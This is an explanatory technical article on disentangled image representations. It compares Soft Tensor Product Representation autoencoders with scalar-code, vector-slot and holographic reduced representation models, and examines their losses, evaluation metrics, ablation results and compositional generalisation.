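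These three terms need only single images. The other two need pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, and a label that identifies that factor but not its values. For example, the first image might show a red floor and a blue wall, and the second a red floor and a red wall. The label would identify wall colour as the factor that differs, without giving the colours of the walls or floors.

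For the swap reconstruction, the model exchanges the wall fillers of the two codes and decodes both results. The first code should now produce the second image, and the second code the first image. If the codes differ only in the wall role, the exchange turns each code into the other, and the term adds no constraint beyond ordinary reconstruction. The term has an effect when another role also encodes some of the wall colour, because the decoder must then produce the right image from a code that combines the new wall filler with traces of the old colour.

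The cross-entropy term applies a softmax to the distances between the two images' codebook vectors in each role, and penalises the model if the resulting probability of the labelled role is low. Suppose there were only two roles, floor and wall. The floor fillers match, so their distance is 0, and the wall fillers are 2.24 apart. The loss is then about 0.10. If the encoder had stored the wall colour in the floor role and vice versa, the loss would be about 2.34. The reconstruction loss would not penalise this mistake, because a decoder can learn the swapped arrangement just as easily.

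A greater distance in the labelled role always lowers this loss, so the term also tends to push codebook vectors apart, which widens the margin for correcting errors.

The weights of the two paired terms vary widely between datasets. On 3D Shapes, the swap reconstruction has a weight of 0.00091 and the cross-entropy 0.00228. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robot arm, the weights are 0.0000 and 1.16, so the cross-entropy alone must assign factors to roles. Sun and colleagues chose the weights with an automatic search for low reconstruction error, not for high disentanglement.

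### What the image pairs contribute

The image pairs give the roles meanings that people can understand, which the algebra alone cannot do. Every change in wall colour is labelled with the same role, so that role's meaning is known before training begins. The pairs also encourage edits that change one factor at a time. Without them, the model loses most of its disentanglement on MPI3D.

This kind of supervision can in principle separate factors without any tensor products. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed it under the name "match pairing" in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. They divided disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A part of a code meant to hold size is consistent if the size never changes while that part stays the same, and restrictive if changing only that part changes nothing except the size. They proved that if every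 part of a code is restrictive, every part is also consistent, so the whole code is disentangled.

Pairs that differ in one factor can teach a model restrictiveness. Suppose a generative model makes pairs by changing only the size part of its code, and these pairs have the same distribution as real pairs that differ only in size. Then only size can change in the model's pairs, so the size part is restrictive. If the same holds for every factor, the code is disentangled, whether each part is a single number or a block of numbers. The proof covers models that match the distribution of pairs exactly. Sun and colleagues' model has different losses, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

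How much supervision this amounts to depends on the data. Sun and colleagues call it minimal because the model is never given a factor's value. Such pairs are easy to produce from an artificial dataset that contains every combination of factors. Shu and colleagues note that outside such datasets, it can be easier to find photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. Pairs that share all factors but one are much harder to find in ordinary photographs than pairs like these, which need to share only one. Sun and colleagues suggest that a robot could create suitable pairs by acting on its surroundings, or that a pretrained vision model could supply the filler vectors and reduce the need for pairs.

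The pairs do not label the fillers, so a user who reads codebook vector 12 from the wall role has to look at pictures with that vector to learn that it means red.

The loss also doesn't require red to have the same vector on the floor and on the wall. The roles share a codebook, but no term compares a filler in one role with a filler in another. Vector 12 could stand for red in the wall role, green in the floor role and "large" in the size role, and the decoder could learn all three meanings. Reading the same vector from the floor and the wall would then not show that they are the same color. This is a serious gap, because shared fillers are the main way a TPR can be more readable than an ordinary slot code.

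On 3D Shapes, the codebook is large enough for the model to give red three unrelated vectors, one for each place where it can occur. The six factors have 10 + 10 + 10 + 8 + 4 + 15 = 57 values in total, and the codebook has 57 vectors. On Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, the codebook is too small to give every value its own vector, with 106 vectors for 227 values. But 199 of those values are types of car, so no single role can give each type its own filler. The model must either merge some types or spread them over several of its ten roles, although the dataset has only three factors.

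A simple way to check sharing in a trained model would be to bind the filler for a red floor to the wall role and see whether the decoder outputs a red wall.

### Do distributed codes help a network learn?

Sun and colleagues present their three reasons for preferring distributed codes (expressiveness, noise and gradient flow) as hypotheses, and say that slot codes "may be misaligned" with deep learning. Sun, Pagnucco and Song make a stronger claim in their slides on the same work, *Soft Tensor Product Representations for Fully Continuous, Compositional Visual Representations*, calling the two "fundamentally incompatible". Their role vectors are orthogonal, so their exact codes differ from slot codes only by a rotation, and each of the three arguments has to hold despite that.

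**Expressiveness.** With the same codebook and the same number of roles, slot codes and distributed codes can represent exactly the same number of combinations. Sun and colleagues argue that each factor can use all four numbers in a four-number distributed code, whereas a slot code of that size with two factors gives each factor only two. In their example, purple is (1, 1), the role of colour is (1, 2), and the binding is (1, 1, 2, 2). The binding occupies all four positions, but its last two numbers are double the first two for every colour, so only two numbers can vary independently.

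The argument about noise is partly right. With a codebook, noise that is equally strong in every direction still affects both codes equally, but a large error in a single number affects them differently. Suppose the first number of the red floor's slot is 1.5 too high. The floor then reads as (2.5, 2), which is closer to blue than to red. If the role vectors are instead (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the same error in one number of the code is split between the floor and the wall. They read as (2.06, 2) and (4.06, 1), and the codebook corrects both.

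The codebook makes this possible because the space between its vectors makes several small errors easier to correct than one large one. But spreading an error can also do harm. If both surfaces were red, an error of 2 would turn both blue in the distributed code but only one blue in the slot code. The benefit also depends on errors affecting individual numbers, and a trained encoder may not make errors of that kind.

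**Gradient flow.** In a slot code, the gradient for the wall colour is zero everywhere outside the wall's block. Sun and colleagues suspect that this limits how much an update to one factor can help the others, and that successive updates to different blocks make the code shift abruptly. In a rotated code, the gradient usually has no zeros, but it is the same gradient in other coordinates. A step that changes only the wall filler in the slot code still changes only the wall filler after the rotation, and by the same amount. Two successive steps also keep their lengths and the angle between them.

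If the roles are not at right angles, an update to one factor also affects another, but this is not obviously helpful. In the room with floor = (1, 0) and wall = (1, 1), the wall colour is the second column of the grid, and the floor colour is the first column minus the second. A gradient step that corrects only the wall colour changes the second column, which shifts the floor colour by the same amount in the opposite direction.

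The equivalence holds for plain gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Sun and colleagues used Adam, which also rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that rotating the parameters rotates the path of stochastic gradient descent without otherwise changing it, and shows that this is not true of Adam.

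For example, suppose the parameters are two scalar fillers, with a gradient of 3 for the floor and 1 for the wall. Adam's first step has about the same size for every parameter, so it changes the floor and the wall equally. If the fillers are instead bound to the role vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the gradient for the resulting vector is (2.83, 1.41), and Adam again changes both entries equally. After unbinding, however, only the floor has changed. Plain gradient descent would change the floor three times as much as the wall in either case.

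The difference can persist through training. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the query and key weights in each attention head. The copies stayed together under plain gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

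Sun and colleagues were somewhat surprised that one-hot roles gave lower disentanglement on MPI3D with the same random seeds, because a rotation turns their codes into slot codes. They suggested that sparse codes might change how individual neurons specialise. Adam could also be the cause, as could the starting weights, since the same seed produces a different initial function when the role vectors change. One could separate these explanations by rotating the starting weights to match the roles and training both versions with plain gradient descent as well as with Adam. Even if Adam were responsible, Singh's results would imply only that the choice of coordinates can affect what a network learns, not that distributed coordinates are generally better for Adam.

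## How Soft TPR codes compare with scalar and vector-slot codes

Testing whether distributed codes help a network learn requires a measure that treats distributed and slot codes alike. Sun and colleagues relied mainly on two standard disentanglement metrics, the FactorVAE score and DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). Both were designed for scalar codes, so applying them to a TPR takes an extra step, which limits what the scores can show.

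### The standard metrics

The FactorVAE score checks whether holding one factor constant across a set of pictures also holds one number constant in their codes:

1. Choose a factor, such as wall colour, and draw a batch of pictures that share its value but vary in everything else.
2. Encode the batch and find the position in the code that varies least.
3. Repeat this for many batches, and match each position with the factor that was most often constant when that position varied least.
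4. Calculate how often this matching identifies the constant factor correctly. That proportion is the score.

A scalar code with one number for the floor and one for the wall scores perfectly, because the second number stays constant across a batch of blue walls. If the code instead stores the sum and difference of those two numbers, both entries vary equally when the wall is held constant, so neither identifies the wall and the score falls to about the level of guessing.

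DCI starts from prediction. One trains decision trees to predict each factor from the code and records how much each number in the code contributes to each prediction. For each number, these contributions are rescaled to shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. With K factors, the number's score is

1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log K

A number scores 1 if it helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each number's usefulness. DCI penalises mixing heavily. With two factors, if 90% of a number's contribution is to predicting the wall colour and 10% to the floor colour, it scores only 0.53.

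DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, but the DCI figures here measure only disentanglement. They don't penalise a code for spreading a factor over several numbers, as long as each number encodes only that factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) does penalise spreading. For each factor, it measures how much more information the factor shares with the most informative number in the code than with the second most informative. Sun and colleagues also report the BetaVAE score, which measures how well a linear classifier can tell which factor two pictures have in common.

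### Scoring a distributed code

Korchemnyi and colleagues argue that these metrics do not suit distributed codes, because no single position in such a code represents a whole factor. In a typical Soft TPR, each of the 512 numbers depends on every role, so applying DCI directly would probably give a low score even if the fillers were easy to unbind.

Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by unbinding and quantising the code first. Each picture then becomes a list of ten whole numbers, one for each role, giving the index of the codebook vector that fills it. If the floor has codebook vector 12 and the wall has vector 31, the list might begin 12, 31. They use this list as the code when computing the FactorVAE score, DCI and MIG. For the BetaVAE score, they compare the two pictures' codebook vectors role by role.

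This fairly measures what a reader who knows the role vectors can recover, but the metrics are not computed on the distributed code itself. A slot code with the same fillers would produce the same ten numbers and therefore the same scores, so a high score cannot show that spreading factors over many numbers makes a code better. At most, a difference in scores could show that one form of code led training to arrange the factors better. Quantising also discards the difference between the Soft TPR z and the exact TPR T*, so the scores don't measure whether that difference contains useful information.

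Korchemnyi and colleagues instead measure the effects of edits on decoded pictures. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier for each factor on labelled pictures.
2. Encode and decode a picture, and record the classifiers' predictions.
3. Change one unit of the code, which is a single number in a scalar code or a whole filler vector in a distributed one.
4. Decode again and note which predictions have changed.

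The Disentanglement Modularity Metric counts how often each prediction changes as a unit takes different values, then calculates the entropy of the softmax of those counts. The Disentanglement Compactness Metric is the absolute difference between the number of predictions that changed and 1. Both metrics average over the units, and lower values are better.

These metrics test whether replacing the wall filler changes the wall and nothing else in the picture, which the ten-number list cannot test. They also compare the new predictions with those for the first reconstruction rather than with the true labels, so a decoder that always draws the wrong shape is not penalized for it.

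However, an unused unit changes no predictions, so the formulas give it the maximum entropy on the first metric and an error of 1 on the second. A Soft TPR has ten roles for datasets with three to seven factors, so its spare roles could count against it. A unit that controls a property with only two values also scores badly on the first metric. Replacing "small" with "large" changes the prediction, but trying "small" again does not, so there is only one change in total. With six factors, the softmax of one change and five zeros has an entropy of 1.69, close to the maximum of 1.79, even though the unit controls exactly one factor.

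Korchemnyi and colleagues acknowledge that their test also requires labelled pictures and factors that are known beforehand, and that its results depend on classifiers that are trained on original pictures but judge reconstructions. A test of this kind would still be a useful addition for the Soft TPR, since clean editing is the main benefit it is meant to offer users.

### The main results

Sun and colleagues compared their model with seven others on Cars3D, 3D Shapes and the photographic version of MPI3D, which has seven factors and 1,036,800 images. They trained each model for 200,000 steps with each of five random seeds.

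Five of the other models produce scalar codes of ten numbers and learn from pairs of pictures. Slow-VAE, Ada-GVAE-k, GVAE and ML-VAE are variational autoencoders. The fifth, by Shu and colleagues, is a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Most of the five receive the same labels as the Soft TPR autoencoder, but Ada-GVAE-k receives only the number of factors that differ, not which ones. The remaining two models, the Visual Concept Tokeniser (VCT) and COMET, produce vector-slot codes and learn without pairs or labels.

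The DCI scores were:

| Model | Code | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft TPR autoencoder | Distributed | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.828 |
| VCT | Vector slots | 0.382 | 0.884 | 0.475 |
| COMET | Vector slots | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Ada-GVAE-k | Scalar | 0.664 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Slow-VAE | Scalar | 0.509 | 0.850 | 0.355 |
| GVAE | Scalar | 0.262 | 0.842 | 0.245 |
| ML-VAE | Scalar | 0.216 | 0.739 | 0.251 |
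| Shu and colleagues' model | Scalar | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.033 |

The Soft TPR autoencoder has a large lead on Cars3D and MPI3D, but Ada-GVAE-k is ahead on 3D Shapes. On the FactorVAE score, the Soft TPR autoencoder leads on all three datasets. Its lead is narrow on Cars3D and 3D Shapes, but on MPI3D it scores 0.949 to VCT's 0.689. Most models score at or near 1 on the BetaVAE score for the two easier datasets, so it barely distinguishes them there.

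The Soft TPR autoencoder's results are less favourable on MIG. It scores 0.620 on MPI3D, well above Slow-VAE's 0.329, but trails Ada-GVAE-k on Cars3D (0.348 against 0.395) and Slow-VAE on 3D Shapes (0.471 against 0.615). This may be because it spreads some factors over several roles, which lowers MIG but not DCI. Such spreading would be unsurprising on Cars3D, because the codebook is too small to give every type of car its own vector.

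The size of Soft TPR's lead over VCT on MPI3D depends on which results are compared. Sun and colleagues report an improvement of 74%, using the score of 0.475 from VCT's original publication. In their appendix, VCT scored 0.611 when they trained it themselves, and the Soft TPR autoencoder scored 0.799 in the same set of results, which is a smaller but still substantial improvement of 31%. On Cars3D, VCT did worse in their own training than in its original publication, scoring only 0.230.

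Shu and colleagues designed their model to learn from this kind of pair, so its near-zero scores are also puzzling. Sun and colleagues say their version reproduced the official results, but its scores here are a poor guide to how well scalar codes can do.

The scalar models did not consistently improve when given at least as many additional parameters as the codebook contains, so extra parameters do not explain Soft TPR's lead over them.

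### Using the codes for other tasks

Besides measuring disentanglement, Sun and colleagues tested how useful the codes are to other networks. One task was to predict continuous factors, such as position, from a picture's code. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average. In the other task, which tested abstract reasoning, a network received the codes of eight pictures arranged in a pattern and had to choose which of six pictures completed it. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

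They gave the scalar models a second chance on both tasks by widening their codes to about the size of a Soft TPR. To do this, they multiplied each of the ten numbers by its own fixed random vector and placed the results side by side. They also adjusted the size of the vector-slot codes. The table gives the best result from any other model in either form:

| Task | Soft TPR | Best other result |
|---|---|---|
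| Factor prediction after 100 training steps: Cars3D | 0.531 | 0.319 (GVAE) |
| The same: 3D Shapes | 0.981 | 0.886 (VCT) |
| The same: MPI3D | 0.732 | 0.557 (Slow-VAE) |
| Factor prediction after full training: Cars3D | 0.910 | 0.957 (Ada-GVAE-k) |
| The same: 3D Shapes | 1.000 | 1.000 (several) |
| The same: MPI3D | 0.882 | 0.981 (Slow-VAE, widened) |
| Factor prediction from 100 labelled pictures: Cars3D | 0.642 | 0.584 (Ada-GVAE-k) |
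| The same: 3D Shapes | 0.464 | 0.751 (COMET, resized) |
| The same: MPI3D | 0.490 | 0.206 (Ada-GVAE-k) |
| Reasoning accuracy after 100 training steps | 0.804 | 0.631 (Ada-GVAE-k, widened) |
| Reasoning accuracy after full training | 0.869 | 0.984 (COMET) |
| Reasoning accuracy from 500 examples | 0.360 | 0.287 (GVAE, widened) |

The Soft TPR clearly outperforms the other models early in training, and usually does so when labelled examples are scarce. With full training and all the examples, other models match or outperform it. The Soft TPR's reasoning accuracy peaks at 0.952 after 10,000 steps, higher than any other model's at that stage, but falls to 0.869 late in training.

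(The paper's main table lists COMET at 0.484 for factor prediction on Cars3D after 100 steps, which would make it the runner-up. The appendix gives −0.484, so the minus sign seems to have gone missing.)

The Soft TPR's early lead in predicting the factors is probably due more to capacity than to disentanglement. After 100 steps on 3D Shapes, its DCI is 0.057, about the same as Slow-VAE's 0.056, yet it predicts the factors with an R² of 0.981, compared with 0.597 for Slow-VAE. The Soft TPR has 512 numbers that can vary independently, and even a barely trained network of that width may preserve a lot of information. VCT, which has 5,120 numbers, also predicts the factors well after 100 steps (0.886) despite a DCI of 0.044.

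Widening the scalar codes does not control for capacity, because ten numbers multiplied by fixed vectors still contain only ten numbers' worth of information. An ordinary autoencoder with 512 numbers and no roles would be a better control. Widening does show that the format of the codes matters a lot to the reasoning network, since it raises Slow-VAE's final accuracy from 0.396 to 0.959 without adding information.

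The same reasoning does not settle the results from 100 labelled pictures, because they use fully trained codes. The Soft TPR has a large lead on MPI3D, and a well-organised code may well be part of the reason. On 3D Shapes, however, COMET does much better despite a far lower DCI.

Sun and colleagues also compared z with T*, the exact TPR that it quantises to. With 100 labelled pictures, z gave better predictions on all three datasets, by 0.638 to 0.361 on Cars3D, 0.481 to 0.447 on 3D Shapes and 0.531 to 0.415 on MPI3D. So the difference between z and T* contains something useful, even though the loss has no term for it.

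This may be because the factors in this task vary continuously or nearly so, rather than because of idioms or ambiguous data, the cases that motivated the soft definition. Suppose two cars face in slightly different directions. Their soft fillers may be close together, which would help the predictor treat the angles as similar, while their codebook vectors may be far apart. If so, part of the soft code's usefulness lies in detail that a reader misses by looking only at codebook entries.

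### A slot code with everything else the same

The comparison with VCT and COMET changes too many things at once to test the effect of distributed codes. Those models have different architectures and receive no labelled pairs. The cleanest control would be a slot code with the same encoder, codebook, losses and supervision, and the appendix contains one. Sun and colleagues replaced the dense role vectors with one-hot ones and left the rest of the model alone. They ran this and several other ablations (versions with one feature changed or removed) on MPI3D:

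| Version | DCI, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.828 ± 0.015 |
| One-hot roles | 0.704 ± 0.135 |
| Much heavier penalty for departing from an exact TPR | 0.598 ± 0.093 |
| One-hot roles and the heavier penalty | 0.225 ± 0.034 |
| Role vectors not at right angles | 0.756 ± 0.039 |
| Decoder receives z instead of T* | 0.718 ± 0.051 |
| No paired losses | 0.225 ± 0.034 |

The slot version scores 0.704, well above VCT's published 0.475, so about two thirds of Soft TPR's headline lead over VCT remains when the code is no longer distributed. Spreading factors over many numbers cannot explain that part of the lead.

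The other third, a difference of 0.124, might come from distributed roles, but the evidence is weak. The slot version's scores vary widely between seeds. If each version had five runs, as in the main experiments, Welch's t-test for a difference between two means gives a p-value of about 0.11. The distributed version also does better on the other three metrics, but these are computed on the same trained models, so they are not independent confirmation. The experiment covers only one dataset, and Sun and colleagues tuned the model's settings with dense roles, which may have slightly disadvantaged the slot version.

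Sun and colleagues suggest that future work should learn overlapping roles, so that the dense code is no longer just a rotated slot code. The version with non-orthogonal roles is a first step, although its roles were random rather than learned. It scored 0.756, lower than the full model and not much higher than the slot version. This gives no sign that overlap helps, but a fair test would have to train the roles.

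The heavier penalty lowers DCI to 0.598. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that relaxing the form of the code helps the model learn. The drop could also occur because a much larger penalty makes the other loss terms count for less, including the term that assigns each factor to its own role. Increasing that term in proportion would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result for one-hot roles combined with the heavier penalty, 0.225 ± 0.034, is identical to the figure another table gives for removing the paired losses. Two unrelated experiments are unlikely to agree to three decimal places in both the mean and the standard deviation, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Until someone checks, it is unwise to conclude from the combined result that distributed roles and a relaxed form reinforce each other.

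If 0.225 is the correct score without paired losses, supervision affects the score far more than the form of the code does. Removing supervision would lower the score by about 0.60, nearly five times the drop from switching to one-hot roles. The unsupervised Soft TPR autoencoder would also do much worse than VCT, an unsupervised vector-slot model.

### Why supervision makes such a difference

The importance of the pairs fits a theoretical result from 2019. Until then, most researchers had tried to learn disentangled codes from single, unlabelled pictures. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general without some further assumption about the model or the data. As Sun and colleagues summarise the proof, there are infinitely many ways to mix the true factors together completely without changing the distribution of the pictures.

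Suppose pictures depend on two independent factors, a and b, each with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. Either pair can describe every picture, and no collection of single pictures would show which pair generated them. A model that learns the second pair may reconstruct the pictures perfectly, even though every number in its code mixes a and b.

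A labelled pair of pictures removes the ambiguity. If the pictures differ only in *a*, one number changes in the first description and both change in the second. The Soft TPR autoencoder receives this information, but VCT does not.

The theorem implies that a distributed code cannot solve the problem by itself, since the ambiguity is in the data and affects every form of code. An unsupervised model can still do well on a particular dataset, and VCT's 0.884 on 3D Shapes shows that suitable built-in assumptions can help a lot.

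### New combinations of familiar factors

People often want disentangled codes because they hope a model trained on red floors and blue walls separately will handle a red floor beside a blue wall. A high DCI score does not show that it will, because DCI measures whether each role carries one factor, and a model can achieve that on combinations from its training data. DCI is also computed for each role separately, so it cannot show whether red has the same codebook vector on the floor and on the wall.

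Sun and colleagues trained their image encoders without withholding whole groups of combinations. Most of the test combinations were new to a predictor trained on 100 labelled pictures, but the encoder could have seen them already. They cite earlier studies that found no strong evidence that disentangled codes improve generalisation to new combinations, and a suggestion that the network processing the code must also be compositional.

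An experiment in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* supports that suggestion. The experiment trained a decoder to draw a blurred spot at a position given by separate horizontal and vertical coordinates, so the input was already perfectly disentangled. Training covered every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but left out a square region in the middle of the picture. Given coordinates in that region, the decoder drew several spots. Roughly speaking, it blended training pictures that had the right horizontal coordinate with others that had the right vertical one.

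The coordinates became mixed again in the decoder's layers. The researchers could prevent this either by changing the architecture and adding regularisation, or by choosing the training pictures so that the network first learned to draw each coordinate separately. The Soft TPR autoencoder has an ordinary convolutional decoder, which could fail in the same way. Its swap loss offers little protection because the target pictures all come from the training pairs.

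How badly a network fails also depends on how new the combinations are. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) control this novelty with a number c, the smallest number of relevant factors that a test picture may share with its closest training picture. Suppose the relevant factors are size, shape and object colour, and the test includes a small blue cube. With c = 2, training might include small cubes in other colours, while with c = 1 the closest training picture might share only the colour.

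A network can pass the easier test without separating the factors. If it has learned "small cube" as a single concept, it can recognise a small blue cube after seeing small cubes in other colours. At c = 1, the combination of small and cube may itself be new, so the network can't rely on this shortcut.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets, including the three that Sun and colleagues used, and kept the amount of training data fixed as they varied c. Almost every model classified perfectly when all the relevant factors matched a training picture, and none generalised properly when no factor did. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly fell as c became smaller. On 3D Shapes, accuracy was clearly lower at c = 1 than in the easier settings. These were supervised classifiers, not autoencoders, so the figures do not carry over to Soft TPRs, but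 the same test could be used on them.

It also suggests that architecture can help. Using a separate network for each factor increases the number of parameters by 600%. The proposed design, which has some separation but shares most of the network, increased it by only 16% and improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested binding more directly in *Support×Operation Factorization*. They edited pictures in one of three places (floor, wall or object) and in one of three ways (shifting the hue, inverting the colours or adding stripes). They then tried to identify both the place and the type of edit from the vectors of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model they left unchanged. Each time, they withheld one of the nine combinations from training and tested on it.

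Their read-out calculates how much has changed in each place and multiplies this by the probability of each type of edit. They compare the design to a TPR, with places as roles and edits as fillers. On an extended version of 3D Shapes, it identified 84.1% of the withheld combinations, compared with 65.3% for a read-out without this factored form. Both received the same supervision, so the comparison is better controlled than the one between Soft TPRs and VCT. The advantage comes from the read-out, not from a distributed code inside the vision model. Performance was much lower on pictures from another renderer, where a related version of the read-out that had to infer the grid of places and edits reached 56.9%.

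Wang and colleagues required every edit in such tests to have its own slot, because matching each edit separately with its best slot can give credit to a read-out that does not distinguish between two edits. For example, a read-out that uses the same internal slot for stripes and inverted colours could receive credit for both.

The one test of Soft TPRs on new combinations of familiar parts used text. Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with simple recurrent ones, dropped the paired losses and used Park and colleagues' version of the bAbI stories, which swaps names between tasks. The error rate rose from 2.79% on familiar combinations to 3.64% on new ones. For the exact TPRs obtained from the same codes, it rose from 4.54% to 6.51%. Park and colleagues' best network made far fewer mistakes on both, but it learned its codes from the correct answers, whereas the Soft TPR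 autoencoder learned its codes only by reconstructing the text.

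## Autoencoders that bind without enlarging the code

An outer product contains more numbers than either of the vectors that produce it, and each level of nesting enlarges it again. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, a 1991 conference paper, Plate proposed a binding operation whose result is as long as each of its inputs. A bound pair can then be the filler of another pair, and the code stays the same length at any depth, but the fillers recovered from it are noisy.

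### Folding the outer product

The operation is circular convolution, written ⊛. For a filler f = (f₀, f₁, f₂) and a role r = (r₀, r₁, r₂), the outer product has nine numbers. Circular convolution adds them up in three groups of three:

- t₀ = f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁
- t₁ = f₀r₁ + f₁r₀ + f₂r₂
- t₂ = f₀r₂ + f₁r₁ + f₂r₀

The two subscripts in each group add up to the same number, counting 3 as 0 and 4 as 1. With f = (1, 2, 3) and r = (2, 1, 0), the grid's rows are (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (6, 3, 0), and the result is t = (5, 5, 8). The grouping is the same for all vectors, so a fixed matrix of zeros and ones turns the outer product into t. For vectors of length d, this matrix compresses d² numbers into d. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) calls this a "basis-dependent" compression, because the groups depend on each number's position in the list. Rotating both vectors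 before binding them does not, in general, just rotate the result.

To unbind, we convolve t with an approximate inverse of the role, formed by keeping the role's first number in place and reversing the order of the rest. For (2, 1, 0) the inverse is (2, 0, 1), and the convolution gives (15, 18, 21). Dividing by 5, the dot product of r with itself, gives (3, 3.6, 4.2), a poor copy of (1, 2, 3). The 15 is 5f₀ + 2f₁ + 2f₂, and the unwanted 2s are the dot products of the role with shifted copies of itself. Plate's solution is to use long random vectors whose numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Such a vector has a norm of about 1, and its dot products with its own shifted copies are close to 0.

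This role also has an exact inverse, (4, −2, 1)/9, which recovers (1, 2, 3) without error. But exact inverses can be numerically unstable, and according to *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021), Plate and others preferred the approximate inverse because it caused smaller errors overall. The exact inverse also doesn't cancel other pairs, because it depends on only one role.

### Noise and the need for a list

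With m pairs in the code, a read-out is the right filler plus noise. In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) calculate that each number of the filler has variance 1/d and each number of the noise has variance of about m/d. Of the noise variance, 1/d comes from the imperfect inverse and the rest from crosstalk. The noise is therefore about √m times as long as the filler, or 3.6 times for 13 pairs, however many numbers the vectors contain. By comparison, the earlier estimate for a TPR with random roles of 100 numbers gave an error of about 35% for 13 pairs.

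Longer vectors also make the right filler easier to identify, because random noise in a high-dimensional space has only a small component in any given direction. The read-out's dot product is about 1 with the right filler and about 0 with an unrelated one, with a typical error of √(m/d) for m pairs stored in d numbers. For three pairs and 512 numbers, the error is about 0.08, so the right filler is easy to pick from a list. Plate calls this list a clean-up memory and considers it a necessary part of the system.

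In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) explains how one vector of length d can store several others of the same length. It stores them "with very poor fidelity", just well enough to recognise them. Three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items contain slightly less than 60 bits of information, which 512 numbers can easily hold.

Nested structures work the same way. For "Jane saw Spot run", Plate's 1991 paper uses the code for "Spot ran" as the filler of the object role. To find out who ran, one can unbind the object and then immediately unbind the agent, which is fast but adds noise at both steps. Cleaning up the object before unbinding the agent gives a better answer, but the clean-up memory must then store "Spot ran" as an item.

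### Why the family is hard to tell apart

Holographic reduced representations (HRRs) belong to a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures, or hyperdimensional computing, which mostly bind, add and unbind vectors of one fixed length. Some members multiply corresponding numbers instead of convolving, and others multiply the filler by a matrix that represents the role. In each case, every number in the result is a weighted sum of products of one filler number and one role number. A fixed matrix W can produce any such result from the outer product. For circular convolution,

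f₁ ⊛ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊛ rₙ = W vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ)

This is a linearly transformed TPR with b = 0. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) mentions a similar unification by Hiratani and Sompolinsky, called quadratic binding, which covers the outer product and circular convolution. Binary versions that round the sum back to zeros and ones do not fit the formula exactly, because rounding is not linear.

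This is why a well-fitting TPR does not show which binding method a network uses. Restricting W to the form that a particular method requires does not always identify the method either. A Fourier transform, a fixed linear map, turns circular convolution into multiplication of corresponding complex numbers, so anyone who can choose the coordinates freely cannot distinguish those two methods.

For someone designing an autoencoder, the choice of W does matter, because it determines how much noise the read-outs contain.

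### ArSyD: binding with paired images

Korchemnyi and colleagues built HRRs into an image autoencoder called ArSyD, short for Architecture for Symbolic Disentanglement. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. A further network turns this into one vector for each factor.
3. Each of these attends over a list of random value vectors for its factor. The output is a weighted sum of the listed vectors.
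4. The model binds each sum to a random vector for the factor, adds up the results and passes the total to the decoder.

Training changes only the networks and the attention weights. The value and factor vectors stay frozen because, according to the researchers, training the value vectors too would lead back to a code in which single positions have meanings.

ArSyD learns from the same kind of labelled pairs as the Soft TPR autoencoder and also exchanges one filler between the two pictures in a pair. Its only loss is the squared error of the two pictures decoded after the exchange.

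ArSyD makes the exchange before binding, so it never unbinds during training and avoids the noise of HRR read-outs. Each factor also has its own list of values, so nothing encourages two roles to share fillers. Korchemnyi and colleagues do not report a version that concatenates the value vectors instead of binding them, so their results cannot show what convolution contributes.

They tested the model on dSprites, which contains simple two-dimensional shapes with five factors, and on pictures of single three-dimensional objects made with the CLEVR generator, with six:

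| Measure | BetaVAE | ArSyD |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites: overlap with the original shape (higher is better) | 96.43% | 98.37% |
| CLEVR: FID, distance from real pictures (lower is better) | 129.68 | 93.72 |
| CLEVR: Disentanglement Modularity Metric (lower is better) | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| CLEVR: Disentanglement Compactness Metric (lower is better) | 2.74 | 1.88 |

ArSyD reconstructs better than BetaVAE, a variational autoencoder with a scalar code, and its edits change fewer unrelated factors, but it is no better on modularity. It also had more supervision, since BetaVAE learns without labelled pairs. The metrics are fairly noisy. In a check at ArSyD's code length, the classifiers used to compute them correctly identified an object's horizontal position in CLEVR only 37% of the time. The FID is also uncertain, because the article reports 103.16 in its text and 93.72 in its table.

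In a separate experiment, Korchemnyi and colleagues built perfect HRR codes from the labels and trained only a decoder on them. The FID on CLEVR was still 80.46, so much of the difference between the generated and real images probably comes from the decoder.

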